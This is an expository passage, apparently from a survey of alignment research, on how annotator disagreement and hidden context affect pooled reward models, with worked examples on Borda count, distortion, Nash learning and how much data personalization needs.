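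In these tests, looking for small differences in score was slightly worse than guessing at finding divisive pairs. Training on every annotator's label didn't fix this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Given one divisive pair and one that people agreed on, their best models picked out the divisive one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

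Later researchers have pursued the same idea. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combined eight reward models and more closely matched the share of annotators who preferred each answer than any single model could. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained AI judges to predict how people's preferences are distributed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts an average and a spread, using two extra reference points called anchors. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), predicted scores more often formed several separate peaks when human ratings were polarized.

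Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared existing reward models' scores with 25 human ratings per answer. The scores matched the average human rating less well for answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop may be statistical, because answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and a correlation usually falls when the values cover a narrower range.

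Accuracy on the majority label doesn't measure how much annotators disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of an item that splits annotators 60 to 40. A model that assigns 100% probability to the majority label is scored as fully correct, even though its prediction doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

### The line between hateful and offensive

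*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a difference in where people draw the line. They note that annotators disagreed about 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful ones and 36% of normal ones. But because offensive is the middle category, annotators can place a borderline offensive post in either neighboring category, so ordinary uncertainty would also produce more disagreement there.

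They trained three versions of the language model BERT to classify the posts:

| Training method | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence in errors at the hateful/offensive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate prediction for each annotator, then averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

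Accuracy drops partly because the test treats the majority label as correct. On a post with a 2–1 vote, one of the three annotators chosen at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. The third method is also a poor test of whether a model can learn individual views, because averaging the predictions combines those views again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this. The clearest result is that the model trained on majority labels was the most certain when it was wrong.

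To test whether careless reading explained the disagreements, the researchers compared the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of pairs who chose different labels, both people highlighted more than half of the words that either one did. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This overlap makes it less likely that the annotators had misread the post, but a short post may contain only one obvious insult, which even a hurried reader would highlight.

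Muhumuza and colleagues also admit that with three annotators, they can't tell a real 2–1 difference of opinion from one person's mistake. Suppose there are only two labels, everyone would agree if they paid attention, and each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time. 27% of posts would still get a 2–1 vote. With 25 annotators, as in Jiang and colleagues' data, eight or more would make a mistake on the same post only about once in 400 posts. More annotators can therefore rule out occasional mistakes as the cause of a large split, but they can't rule out that the post is ambiguous.

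### Datasets that keep annotators apart

To find stable differences, researchers need to know which judgments came from the same person. PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, both record this.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
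| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Many people rated each conversation in DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), one part has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, and the other has 350 with about 120 each. The researchers recruited raters from different demographic groups, including people in India and the United States for the larger part.

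Ideally, researchers would divide the variation in each dataset into a part due to individuals, a part due to groups, and a remainder. The published figures give only part of this breakdown.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attributes people's choices "somewhat" to group affiliation and "somewhat" to individual differences, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes. The study's design makes that difficult to measure because only one person judged each prompt. A participant who gives low ratings may be strict or may ask hard questions. A substantial part of the variation also seems to come from neither source, since one in five repeated exchanges received ratings at least 15 points apart from the same person.

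For the smaller part of DICES, *GRASP* (2023) reports an index of how much more people agree with members of their own group than with outsiders, where 1 means no difference. It is 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race or ethnicity, and 1.26 for gender and race combined. These values suggest that most disagreement is within groups, although they are not shares of variation. They don't show how much of this disagreement comes from stable differences between people and how much from mistakes.

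Enough annotators in Community Alignment rated the same prompts to separate differences between people from differences between prompts, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues draw their main evidence about variation from a separate survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Every country had many people on each side, so nationality doesn't determine what a person prefers.

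The survey can't show how much of that spread reflects real differences between people. Each participant saw 20 prompts, and probably about seven of them concerned each of the two main value dimensions. With so few choices, people with identical tendencies would still get different scores by chance.

In other datasets, the share of variation explained by the item itself differs widely. The text being judged explained up to 70% in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), while the item explained about 12% of the variation in a single rating in *Two Emojis of Difference*. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared written and spoken answers and found that moderately reliable ratings required three or four people per item, and good ones required about nine times the annotation cost of a single rating. If moderate means a reliability of 0.5 and good means 0.75, the item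 explains roughly a quarter of the variation in one person's rating.

How much disagreement comes from differences between people also depends on the answers they can choose from. If all four answers to the grieving user are secular, nobody can show a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional answer. Asking the model to write four answers with different values raised this to 60%.

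They then tested whether models could learn such preferences from PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge to choose answers that fitted a given value. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 language models, fine-tuning barely moved the models toward that value. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones in about 70–90% of comparisons. So a dataset can identify every annotator and still make people look more alike than they are. *PLURAL* (2026) also criticizes PRISM for lacking value diversity and tilting strongly toward Western countries.

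## What a pooled reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers usually train the reward model without information about who made each comparison, even when the dataset records it. The annotator's identity and the instructions they received then become part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. When hidden context leads people to choose differently, the model has to give each answer a single score, which often doesn't reflect the average benefit to users.

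### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while low-income students lose advice they need to afford college.

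To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when they see the aid information and 20% gain 10. The average benefit of showing it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

so on average, users are better off with the information. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of comparisons go against it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 20% win rate into a reward gap of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, and a chatbot trained on that score will leave the information out.

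People don't choose so consistently in practice. Suppose instead that each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values. A high-income student then picks the aid information σ(−1) = 27% of the time, and a low-income student picks it σ(10) = 99.995% of the time. Overall, it wins 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 41.5% of comparisons, so the pooled model fits a reward gap of ln(0.415 / 0.585) = −0.34.

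The gap is smaller because people who care only a little choose less consistently, but it still has the wrong sign. Even if low-income students gained 1,000 from the grant instead of 10, the win rate would stay at 41.5%, because they already choose the information nearly every time.

Noisier annotators would give a better result. If everyone's values had a tenth as much effect on their choices, the win rate would be 0.8 × σ(−0.1) + 0.2 × σ(1) = 52.6%, and the model would favor the aid information. The high-income students would be choosing almost at random, while the low-income students would still choose the information 73% of the time. In such data, the only evidence of how much people care is how often they choose against their own interests.

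### Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled model's ranking depends on which other answers people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer:

Borda count of A = average over the other answers B of P(A preferred to B)

The name comes from an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often in the data and that the model can give each answer any score.

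When the fit is as good as possible, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins must have the highest scores.

This isn't the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

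| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Win rates | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

In every pair, most users prefer the answer with the higher average value. The pooled model still ranks B first because B does so well against C. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first.

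Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to test how often the choice of comparisons affects the ranking of answers. They estimated how much different political groups valued each option, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each option appeared in the comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136. Whoever decides which answers annotators see can therefore affect which answer the model ranks highest, even with unlimited data.

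Borda count can also favor an answer that nobody likes much. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but the medium summary beats each of them 50.3% of the time. That margin is too small to make much difference to a real chatbot, but it would grow if people chose more consistently, because two-thirds of users prefer the medium summary to the long one and two-thirds prefer it to the short one.

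### When pooling is harmless

Pooling still ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from that average behave like noise that is equally spread for every answer. The student-aid example breaks this condition. Leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, so nobody deviates from the average. Showing it is worth 2.2 less than its average value to 80% of users and 8.8 more to the other 20%.

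With only two answers, a weaker condition is enough. If the differences in value are symmetrical, so that for every person 3 units above the average another is 3 units below, the majority will prefer the answer with the higher average value. Pooling goes wrong when the differences are lopsided, with many people caring a little about one answer and a few caring a lot about the other. Developers can expect that pattern with information about a rare illness or a disability, for instance, but probably less often with punctuation.

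A different voting rule can't solve the problem in general because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half the people in each population choose B, so the two produce identical data, even though B is better than A on average only in the first.

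That proof assumes that people always choose what is better for them. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which the probability of choosing an answer changes smoothly with its value, including Bradley-Terry. One particular level of noise happened to fix the problem in the student-aid example, but no method can rely on noise to do so.

### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage using distortion, a concept from voting theory. They divide the average benefit users would get from the best possible chatbot by the average benefit they get from the one that training produces when given unlimited comparisons. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a ratio of 2 means that users could have had twice the benefit. A method's distortion is its highest ratio across all possible populations.

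Their model puts every person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(β × (value of A − value of B)). The number β sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each person gives one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by 1 | Unavoidable distortion |
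|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

At β = 5, every method therefore has some population in which it delivers only about 40% of the benefit that a single well-chosen answer could provide. The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about how much people care. Noisy students gave a better result for the same reason.

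Building such a population shows where the 2.53 comes from. Suppose 19.9% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 80.1% get 0.1 from each of the ordinary answers and nothing from the special one. At β = 5, every pair of answers splits users 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.199 and the ordinary ones 0.080 each, a ratio of about 2.5. Shrinking the majority's benefit and adjusting the group sizes raises the ratio to 2.53. But since every comparison is a tie, a training method can only pick the special answer by chance, and with hundreds of answers it will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

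Standard training can do worse than this minimum. If nothing keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, its distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the minimum (6.4 at β = 5). If the chatbot has to stay close, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The exponential result comes from an example with three answers. The chatbot almost never gives answer C, and the limit on how far training can move it keeps C rare, so training can only shift it between A and B. But most of the comparisons in the data are against C, so the scores for A and B mainly reflect how each does against C, which can be a poor guide to which of the two is better. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting chatbot, so the exponential result may not apply to developers who collect data that way.

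### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a single score. It then searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. That mix is the equilibrium of a game between two players who each try to give the answer people prefer. In the three-answer example, the method always gives A, because A beats both B and C.

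Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, even when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. Their proof has two steps. By construction, the chatbot wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average benefit. And at a given β, there is a limit to how much better on average an alternative can be if it wins no more than half the time.

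*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains that the method can also represent preferences that run in a circle, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of single scores can do that. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarization experiment in which Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with standard RLHF. It also notes the main drawback, that training must solve a two-sided game instead of a simpler minimization problem.

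But Nash learning wouldn't help the low-income students. With only two answers, it chooses the one that wins more than half the time, which is the answer without the aid information. On Gölz and colleagues' scale, the answer with the information has an average value of 0.2 and the answer without it has an average value of 0.08, a distortion of 2.5. The students' choices correspond to β = 10, where the guarantee allows a distortion of up to 5.

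The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. In the group it served worst, the distortion averaged 1.28, so the best fixed choice for that group would have given its members 28% more benefit. A version that could treat groups differently reduced the distortion to 1.08.

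A distortion of 1.28 is far below the worst cases above. Shirali and colleagues also found a fairly small loss when they simulated three equally common types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length answers. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average value in 89.6% of test cases, and training on comparisons where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. At least one group of researchers seems to think the worst-case results are too gloomy, since *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner." The bounds establish that large losses are possible, but how common they are depends on how often a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

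### Does it follow that pooling fails people?

The case against pooling is that it fails some people because people differ, their identities are hidden from the model, and comparisons show only which response someone prefers, not how strongly. Each part of this argument needs some qualification.

The premise that people differ holds only for some questions. Nobody benefits from a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and some of the disagreement in preference data comes from carelessness or vague prompts. For the premise to hold, what is good for people must vary from person to person, as in the student-aid example, and the differences must be large enough to matter.

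Even when a reward model isn't given a person's identity, the conversation can partly reveal it. If a student writes that her family can't pay tuition, a text-based reward model can use that detail to score the aid information highly. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard the annotators had used. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite one.

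Comparisons convey little more than the order of preference. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that this causes trouble even when all annotators agree. If a chatbot can't distinguish between several kinds of question and must use one strategy for all of them, each question in effect counts as a vote. Comparisons can then favor a strategy that often wins by a small margin, even when another strategy has the highest total value but is never the best for any question.

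Still, developers can use more than the order in which people rank responses. They can keep the strength ratings they commonly discard, or record when two choices came from the same person. In the student-aid example with noisy choices, students choose the information 41.5% of the time. If all users were alike and each had a 41.5% chance of choosing it, a person asked twice would choose it both times in 17% of cases. With the real mixture of students, the figure is 26%, because the low-income students choose it every time. Developers can tell these two situations apart using linked pairs of choices, but not using anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people differ and to correct the training partway toward the average value.

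The conclusion combines two kinds of failure. The first two premises alone imply that if two people need different answers to the same prompt and the model can't tell them apart, it must fail at least one of them. Even a model that maximized average benefit would show the aid information to the 80% of students who lose 1 from it. The third premise is needed only for the claim that pooling can also fail the population as a whole, by giving it less average benefit than some other single answer would.

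### Should strong preferences count for more?

A defender of pooling could accept all this and still argue for majority rule. Elections give each person one vote regardless of how much they care, and many people think that is fair. The argument is somewhat persuasive when everyone has to live with the same answer. Shirali and colleagues allow that a universal chatbot may be better than a personalized one where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They add that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

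However, a pooled model can rank B above A even when 60% of users prefer A, so it isn't majority rule. The annotators are also unelected and may be quite unlike the people the chatbot serves. More importantly, a chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It could show the aid information to students who need it without taking anything from the rest.

Counting intensity also risks rewarding exaggeration. If a preference of 10 outweighs ten preferences of 1, Karl, who likes blunt answers, has a good reason to report a 10 every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

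Ignoring intensity doesn't remove the incentive to lie, though, because voters can manipulate Borda count too. Suppose that three of five users rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons with the other answers, and B wins 70%. If the two who favor B falsely rank C, everyone's last choice, above A, then A's win rate drops to 60% and B comes first.

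Paid annotators like Ruth probably have little reason to do this, since they may never use the chatbot. Users who know that their feedback will change a product have more reason to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defense called the Median-of-MLEs, under which annotators can gain only a little by misreporting. A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't change when an extreme value becomes more extreme. But for the same reason, it doesn't reflect how much a small group has at stake. In the aid example, the median student loses 1 from seeing the information, however much the low-income students gain.

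The hardest objection is that comparing intensities between people requires a common scale. The average of +1.2 makes sense only if a low-income student's 10 is in the same units as a high-income student's −1. If the low-income students' numbers were inflated by more than a factor of 2.5, the true average would be negative. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same β. Under that assumption, someone who chooses erratically, like Ben, counts as caring less.

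For student aid, outside evidence can settle which harm is greater, because being unable to afford college is plainly worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. When people disagree about whether answers should be blunt or sympathetic, there may be no such evidence, and "average benefit" may not have a definite value. A system that gives each person their own answer mostly avoids this problem because it only has to weigh that person's preferences against each other.

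### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own response is distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts an average μ and a spread s, and is trained with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. The formula treats each comparison as if the model drew one value at random for each answer and the higher value won. A wide spread suggests that people value the answer differently, or judge it by different standards.

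To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance, which is the variance of the average scores across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an answer. A value of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean more of the variation comes from hidden context.

| Training data | Average-and-spread version | Version with ten fixed values |
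|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the standard hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But 0.53 indicates a mixture in one column and a single standard in the other, so a developer needs a comparison value to judge a dataset. The test was also easy, since helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict directly and the researchers had hidden which standard applied. Differences between people who all judge helpfulness may be much harder to detect.

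Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual approach, fitting a model by minimizing an average penalty, can't reliably determine from anonymous comparisons how much people differ. DPL produces an estimate only because it assumes a particular form for the differences, such as a bell curve. It also counts a single person's inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide spread may mean that people want different things or that everyone is unsure. A developer can use DPL to find answers worth investigating, but it can't identify who disagrees, so learning what Karl wants requires other data.

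Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. With the ten-value version of DPL, ranking answers by the bottom of their predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious ranking, the same version scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts.

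Caution works well when a divisive answer is likely to be dangerous, but it would make things worse in the students' case. The aid information's lowest value is −1 and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone, so a cautious model would leave the information out no matter how much the low-income students gained from it.

### People who label more count for more

So far we have assumed, as Gölz and colleagues do, that each person contributes equally to the data. But the standard training penalty sums over comparisons rather than people, so someone who makes 100 comparisons has five times the influence of someone who makes 20.

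When some annotators make more comparisons than others, a pooled reward model can favor the style that only a minority prefers. Suppose that seven of ten annotators prefer sympathetic answers and make 20 comparisons each, while the three who prefer blunt answers make 100 each. Of the 440 comparisons, 300 favor the blunt answer, so the model fits a reward gap of ln(300 / 140) = 0.76 in favor of bluntness. A developer who looked only at the pooled data would conclude that 68% of annotators prefer blunt answers, when only 30% do.

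In the IFLLM dataset, fewer than half of the workers did most of the tasks. Implicit feedback probably makes this imbalance worse, because heavy users of a product produce more feedback.

If the developer knows who made each comparison, the remedy is to weight each one by 1 divided by the number that person made. This adds noise, since the few comparisons from occasional annotators now have a large effect. It also only restores one vote per person, so the low-income students would still be outvoted.

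### Rewards standardized across users

Pooling can also return after the reward model is finished. During reinforcement learning, many developers use the GRPO algorithm, which generates a group of answers and calculates an "advantage" for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

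Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, point out that this biases training if the rewards are personal but the average and standard deviation are pooled across users. Ana and Ben, whose signals had different baselines and gains, show how. Suppose that their raw readings serve as rewards:

| Person and answer | Reward | Pooled advantage | Advantage within person |
|---|---|---|---|
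| Ana, liked | 4 | −0.35 | +1 |
| Ana, disliked | 2 | −1.47 | −1 |
| Ben, liked | 6.5 | +1.05 | +1 |
| Ben, disliked | 6 | +0.77 | −1 |

With pooled statistics, training discourages the answer that Ana likes and encourages the one that Ben dislikes. The error comes from comparing Ana's rewards with Ben's, not from the reward model, which ranked the answers correctly for each person.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' alternative, PARPO, handles general quality and personal preference separately. For personal preference, it keeps a running average and variance of each user's rewards, which they call an anchor. They tested it on a benchmark for personal assistants with 16 user personas. The full system scored 0.771 overall, compared with 0.723 when they replaced PARPO with GRPO. Keeping the two kinds of reward separate but removing the anchors gave 0.725, so nearly all the improvement seems to depend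 on the anchors. But the test used personas and automated scoring, and the researchers don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

The published formula doesn't fully remove the pooling, either. It subtracts either the group's average or the user's own running average minus a margin, whichever is higher. When a group mixes Ana and Ben, its average is 4.6 and Ana's is 3, so PARPO would still subtract the group's average from Ana's rewards and discourage the answer she likes. It corrects the error only for people like Ben, whose rewards are above average. This problem disappears if each group contains answers for only one user, but then GRPO's average is already personal.

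Scaling rewards within each person would correct both cases in the table, but it would again remove intensity, and it requires data that a new user hasn't yet provided.

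## How much data from one person is enough

A developer may collect data on one user either to find out whether the shared reward model mispredicts that user's preferences or to predict them more accurately than the shared model does. Improving on the shared model's predictions usually takes fewer judgments than proving that they are wrong.

### Detecting a misread person

Suppose that a developer shows a user pairs of answers and counts how often the user picks the one that the shared model scores higher. If the scores had nothing to do with the user's tastes, the model would be right half of the time. For a user whose tastes run against the majority's, it will be right less often than that, but over a few comparisons this can also happen by bad luck. To tell an accuracy of p from 50%, the developer needs about

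n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p))²

comparisons. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5% (counting surprisingly high accuracy as well as low), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True accuracy for this user | Comparisons needed, one user | Comparisons needed per user, screening 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 783 | about 2,400 |
| 40% | 194 | about 600 |
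| 33% | 66 | about 200 |
| 20% | 20 | about 60 |

The comparisons have to be the user's own. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that the statistical power of a study of one person depends on how often researchers observe that person. If a company has a million users but only three comparisons from Karl, who prefers blunt answers, the other users' data can't make up for the shortage.

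Most preference datasets have too few comparisons per person to identify users for whom a model does worse than chance. PRISM has a median of 19, and researchers need some of those to fit their models. In the split used by *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the median user has 15 left for testing. With 15, the model's accuracy for a user is clearly below chance only if it is right on three or fewer, and a model with a true accuracy of 40% does that badly about 9% of the time. A search would therefore miss about nine in ten such users, and the paper cautions that a null result on PRISM may reflect the small sample. The median of 67 in Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, is enough to find most users for whom the model's true accuracy is 33%, but only about a third of those for whom it is 40%.

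Screening many people at once adds false alarms. Suppose the shared model is right 60% of the time for 950 users and 40% of the time for another 50. The developer collects 15 comparisons from each user and flags everyone for whom the model is right on fewer than half. This catches about 39 of the 50 users, but it also flags about 202 of the other 950, so about five out of six flags are wrong. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons a much stricter test needs, one with only a 5% chance of raising any false alarm among 1,000 users whose true accuracy is 50%. Treating the flags as provisional and collecting more comparisons from only those 241 people requires less data.

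A strong, specific preference is much easier to detect if the developer knows which feature to test. If Karl always picks the blunt answer, six comparisons between blunt and sympathetic answers are enough, because a model that was guessing would get all six right or all six wrong only 3% of the time. But perhaps only one in ten of his comparisons involves that contrast. If the model gets all of those wrong and about 70% of the rest right, its overall accuracy for Karl is about 63%, which looks fine. The developer could test bluntness, length and other features separately, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

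All these figures are based on the assumption that each comparison is new evidence. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes the same assumption when one user compares the same pair several times. But people may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, so showing them different pairs is safer.

### The reliability paradox

A signal that responds in nearly the same way in everyone can be almost useless for telling people apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) demonstrated this with seven classic psychology tasks in *The reliability paradox*. In one of them, the flanker task, a person reports which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. People are slower on average when the arrows conflict, and psychologists use the size of the slowdown to measure self-control.

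Hedge and colleagues had students do the tasks twice, three weeks apart, and calculated

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

A reliability near 1 means that the task ranks people in much the same order both times, and a reliability of 0 means that the first ranking does not predict the second. The reliability of the flanker slowdown was 0.40 in one group of students and 0.57 in another. In a different task, which used large letters made up of small ones, students identified the large letter faster. The size of this effect was similar in every session, but its reliability was 0.

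The paradox arises because experimenters want everyone to react alike. When people do, an average effect is easy to reproduce, but they differ too little to be ranked reliably. Taking the difference between two conditions often makes the ranking even less reliable. Students' reaction times in the separate flanker conditions had reliabilities of 0.62 to 0.74, but subtracting one condition's times from the other's removes each student's general speed, which is stable, and combines the noise from both.

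Low reliability can have opposite implications for a developer. If people barely differ, a shared rule suits them all, and personal calibration would mostly add noise. If people differ a lot but the readings are very noisy, the shared rule may be inaccurate for many of them, and the developer needs more data to find out. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to estimate the differences between people and the noise separately.

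*Attentional control data collection* does this for a database of experiments like the flanker task. In the median dataset, the standard deviation of people's true effects was 0.12 times that of the noise in a single trial, or about one-eighth. If g is this ratio and each person does L trials per condition, the reliability of the difference is

g² / (g² + 2/L)

With g = 0.2, 100 trials per condition give a reliability of 0.67. With g = 0.1, it takes about 500 trials per condition to reach 0.71, and few users would judge that many chatbot answers.

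Better tests reduce the amount of data needed from each person. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* redesigned some of these tasks to make people process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. The equivalent for preference data would be to choose pairs of answers that people disagree about.

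### Own data, pooled data or a mixture

A developer can try to improve on the shared model for one person without first proving that it misreads them. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the choice between a shared and a personal model as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model fitted to everyone has plenty of data but is biased for anyone who differs from the average. Fitting a model to one person avoids that bias, but its estimates then depend on which few examples were collected.

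Suppose that the developer wants to estimate how much a user favors sympathetic answers over blunt ones, measured as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The average gap is 1, and people's true gaps vary around it with a variance of 0.25. About two-thirds of people then have gaps between 0.5 and 1.5. A single choice is weak evidence of a person's gap. When the person is almost evenly split, a choice is worth about as much as a direct reading of the gap with a noise variance of 4. (The formula is only approximate when there are very few choices, but it is good enough to show the trade.)

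The pooled estimate is 1 for everyone. Its squared error for one person is the squared distance between that person and the average, and this averages 0.25 across the population no matter how much data each person provides. The average of a person's own n judgments has an expected squared error of 4/n. This equals 0.25 at n = 16, so a person's own average has the lower expected error once they have given more than 16 judgments.

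Partial pooling combines them:

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × population average, where w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

The weight w is the variance between people divided by the total variance, which makes it the reliability of the person's own average. The expected squared error is w² × 4/n + (1 − w)² × 0.25.

| Judgments from the person | Weight on own data | Error, own data | Error, pooled | Error, partly pooled |
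|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Partial pooling has the lowest average error in every row of the table, and it helps a little with as few as four judgments. A test needs 194 judgments to show that a model is right only 40% of the time. The test needs far more because it is designed to avoid false alarms, while an estimate only has to be closer to the truth on average.

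But these are averages over the whole population. Suppose that Mara's true gap is −0.5, so she mildly prefers blunt answers and is 1.5 below the average. After four judgments, her own data gets a weight of 0.2, and her estimate is typically 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.7, so the developer would keep sending her sympathetic answers. The expected squared error is 1.48, of which 1.2² = 1.44 comes from the pull toward the average and 0.04 from noise. The error would be 1.0 using only her own data and 2.25 using the pooled estimate.

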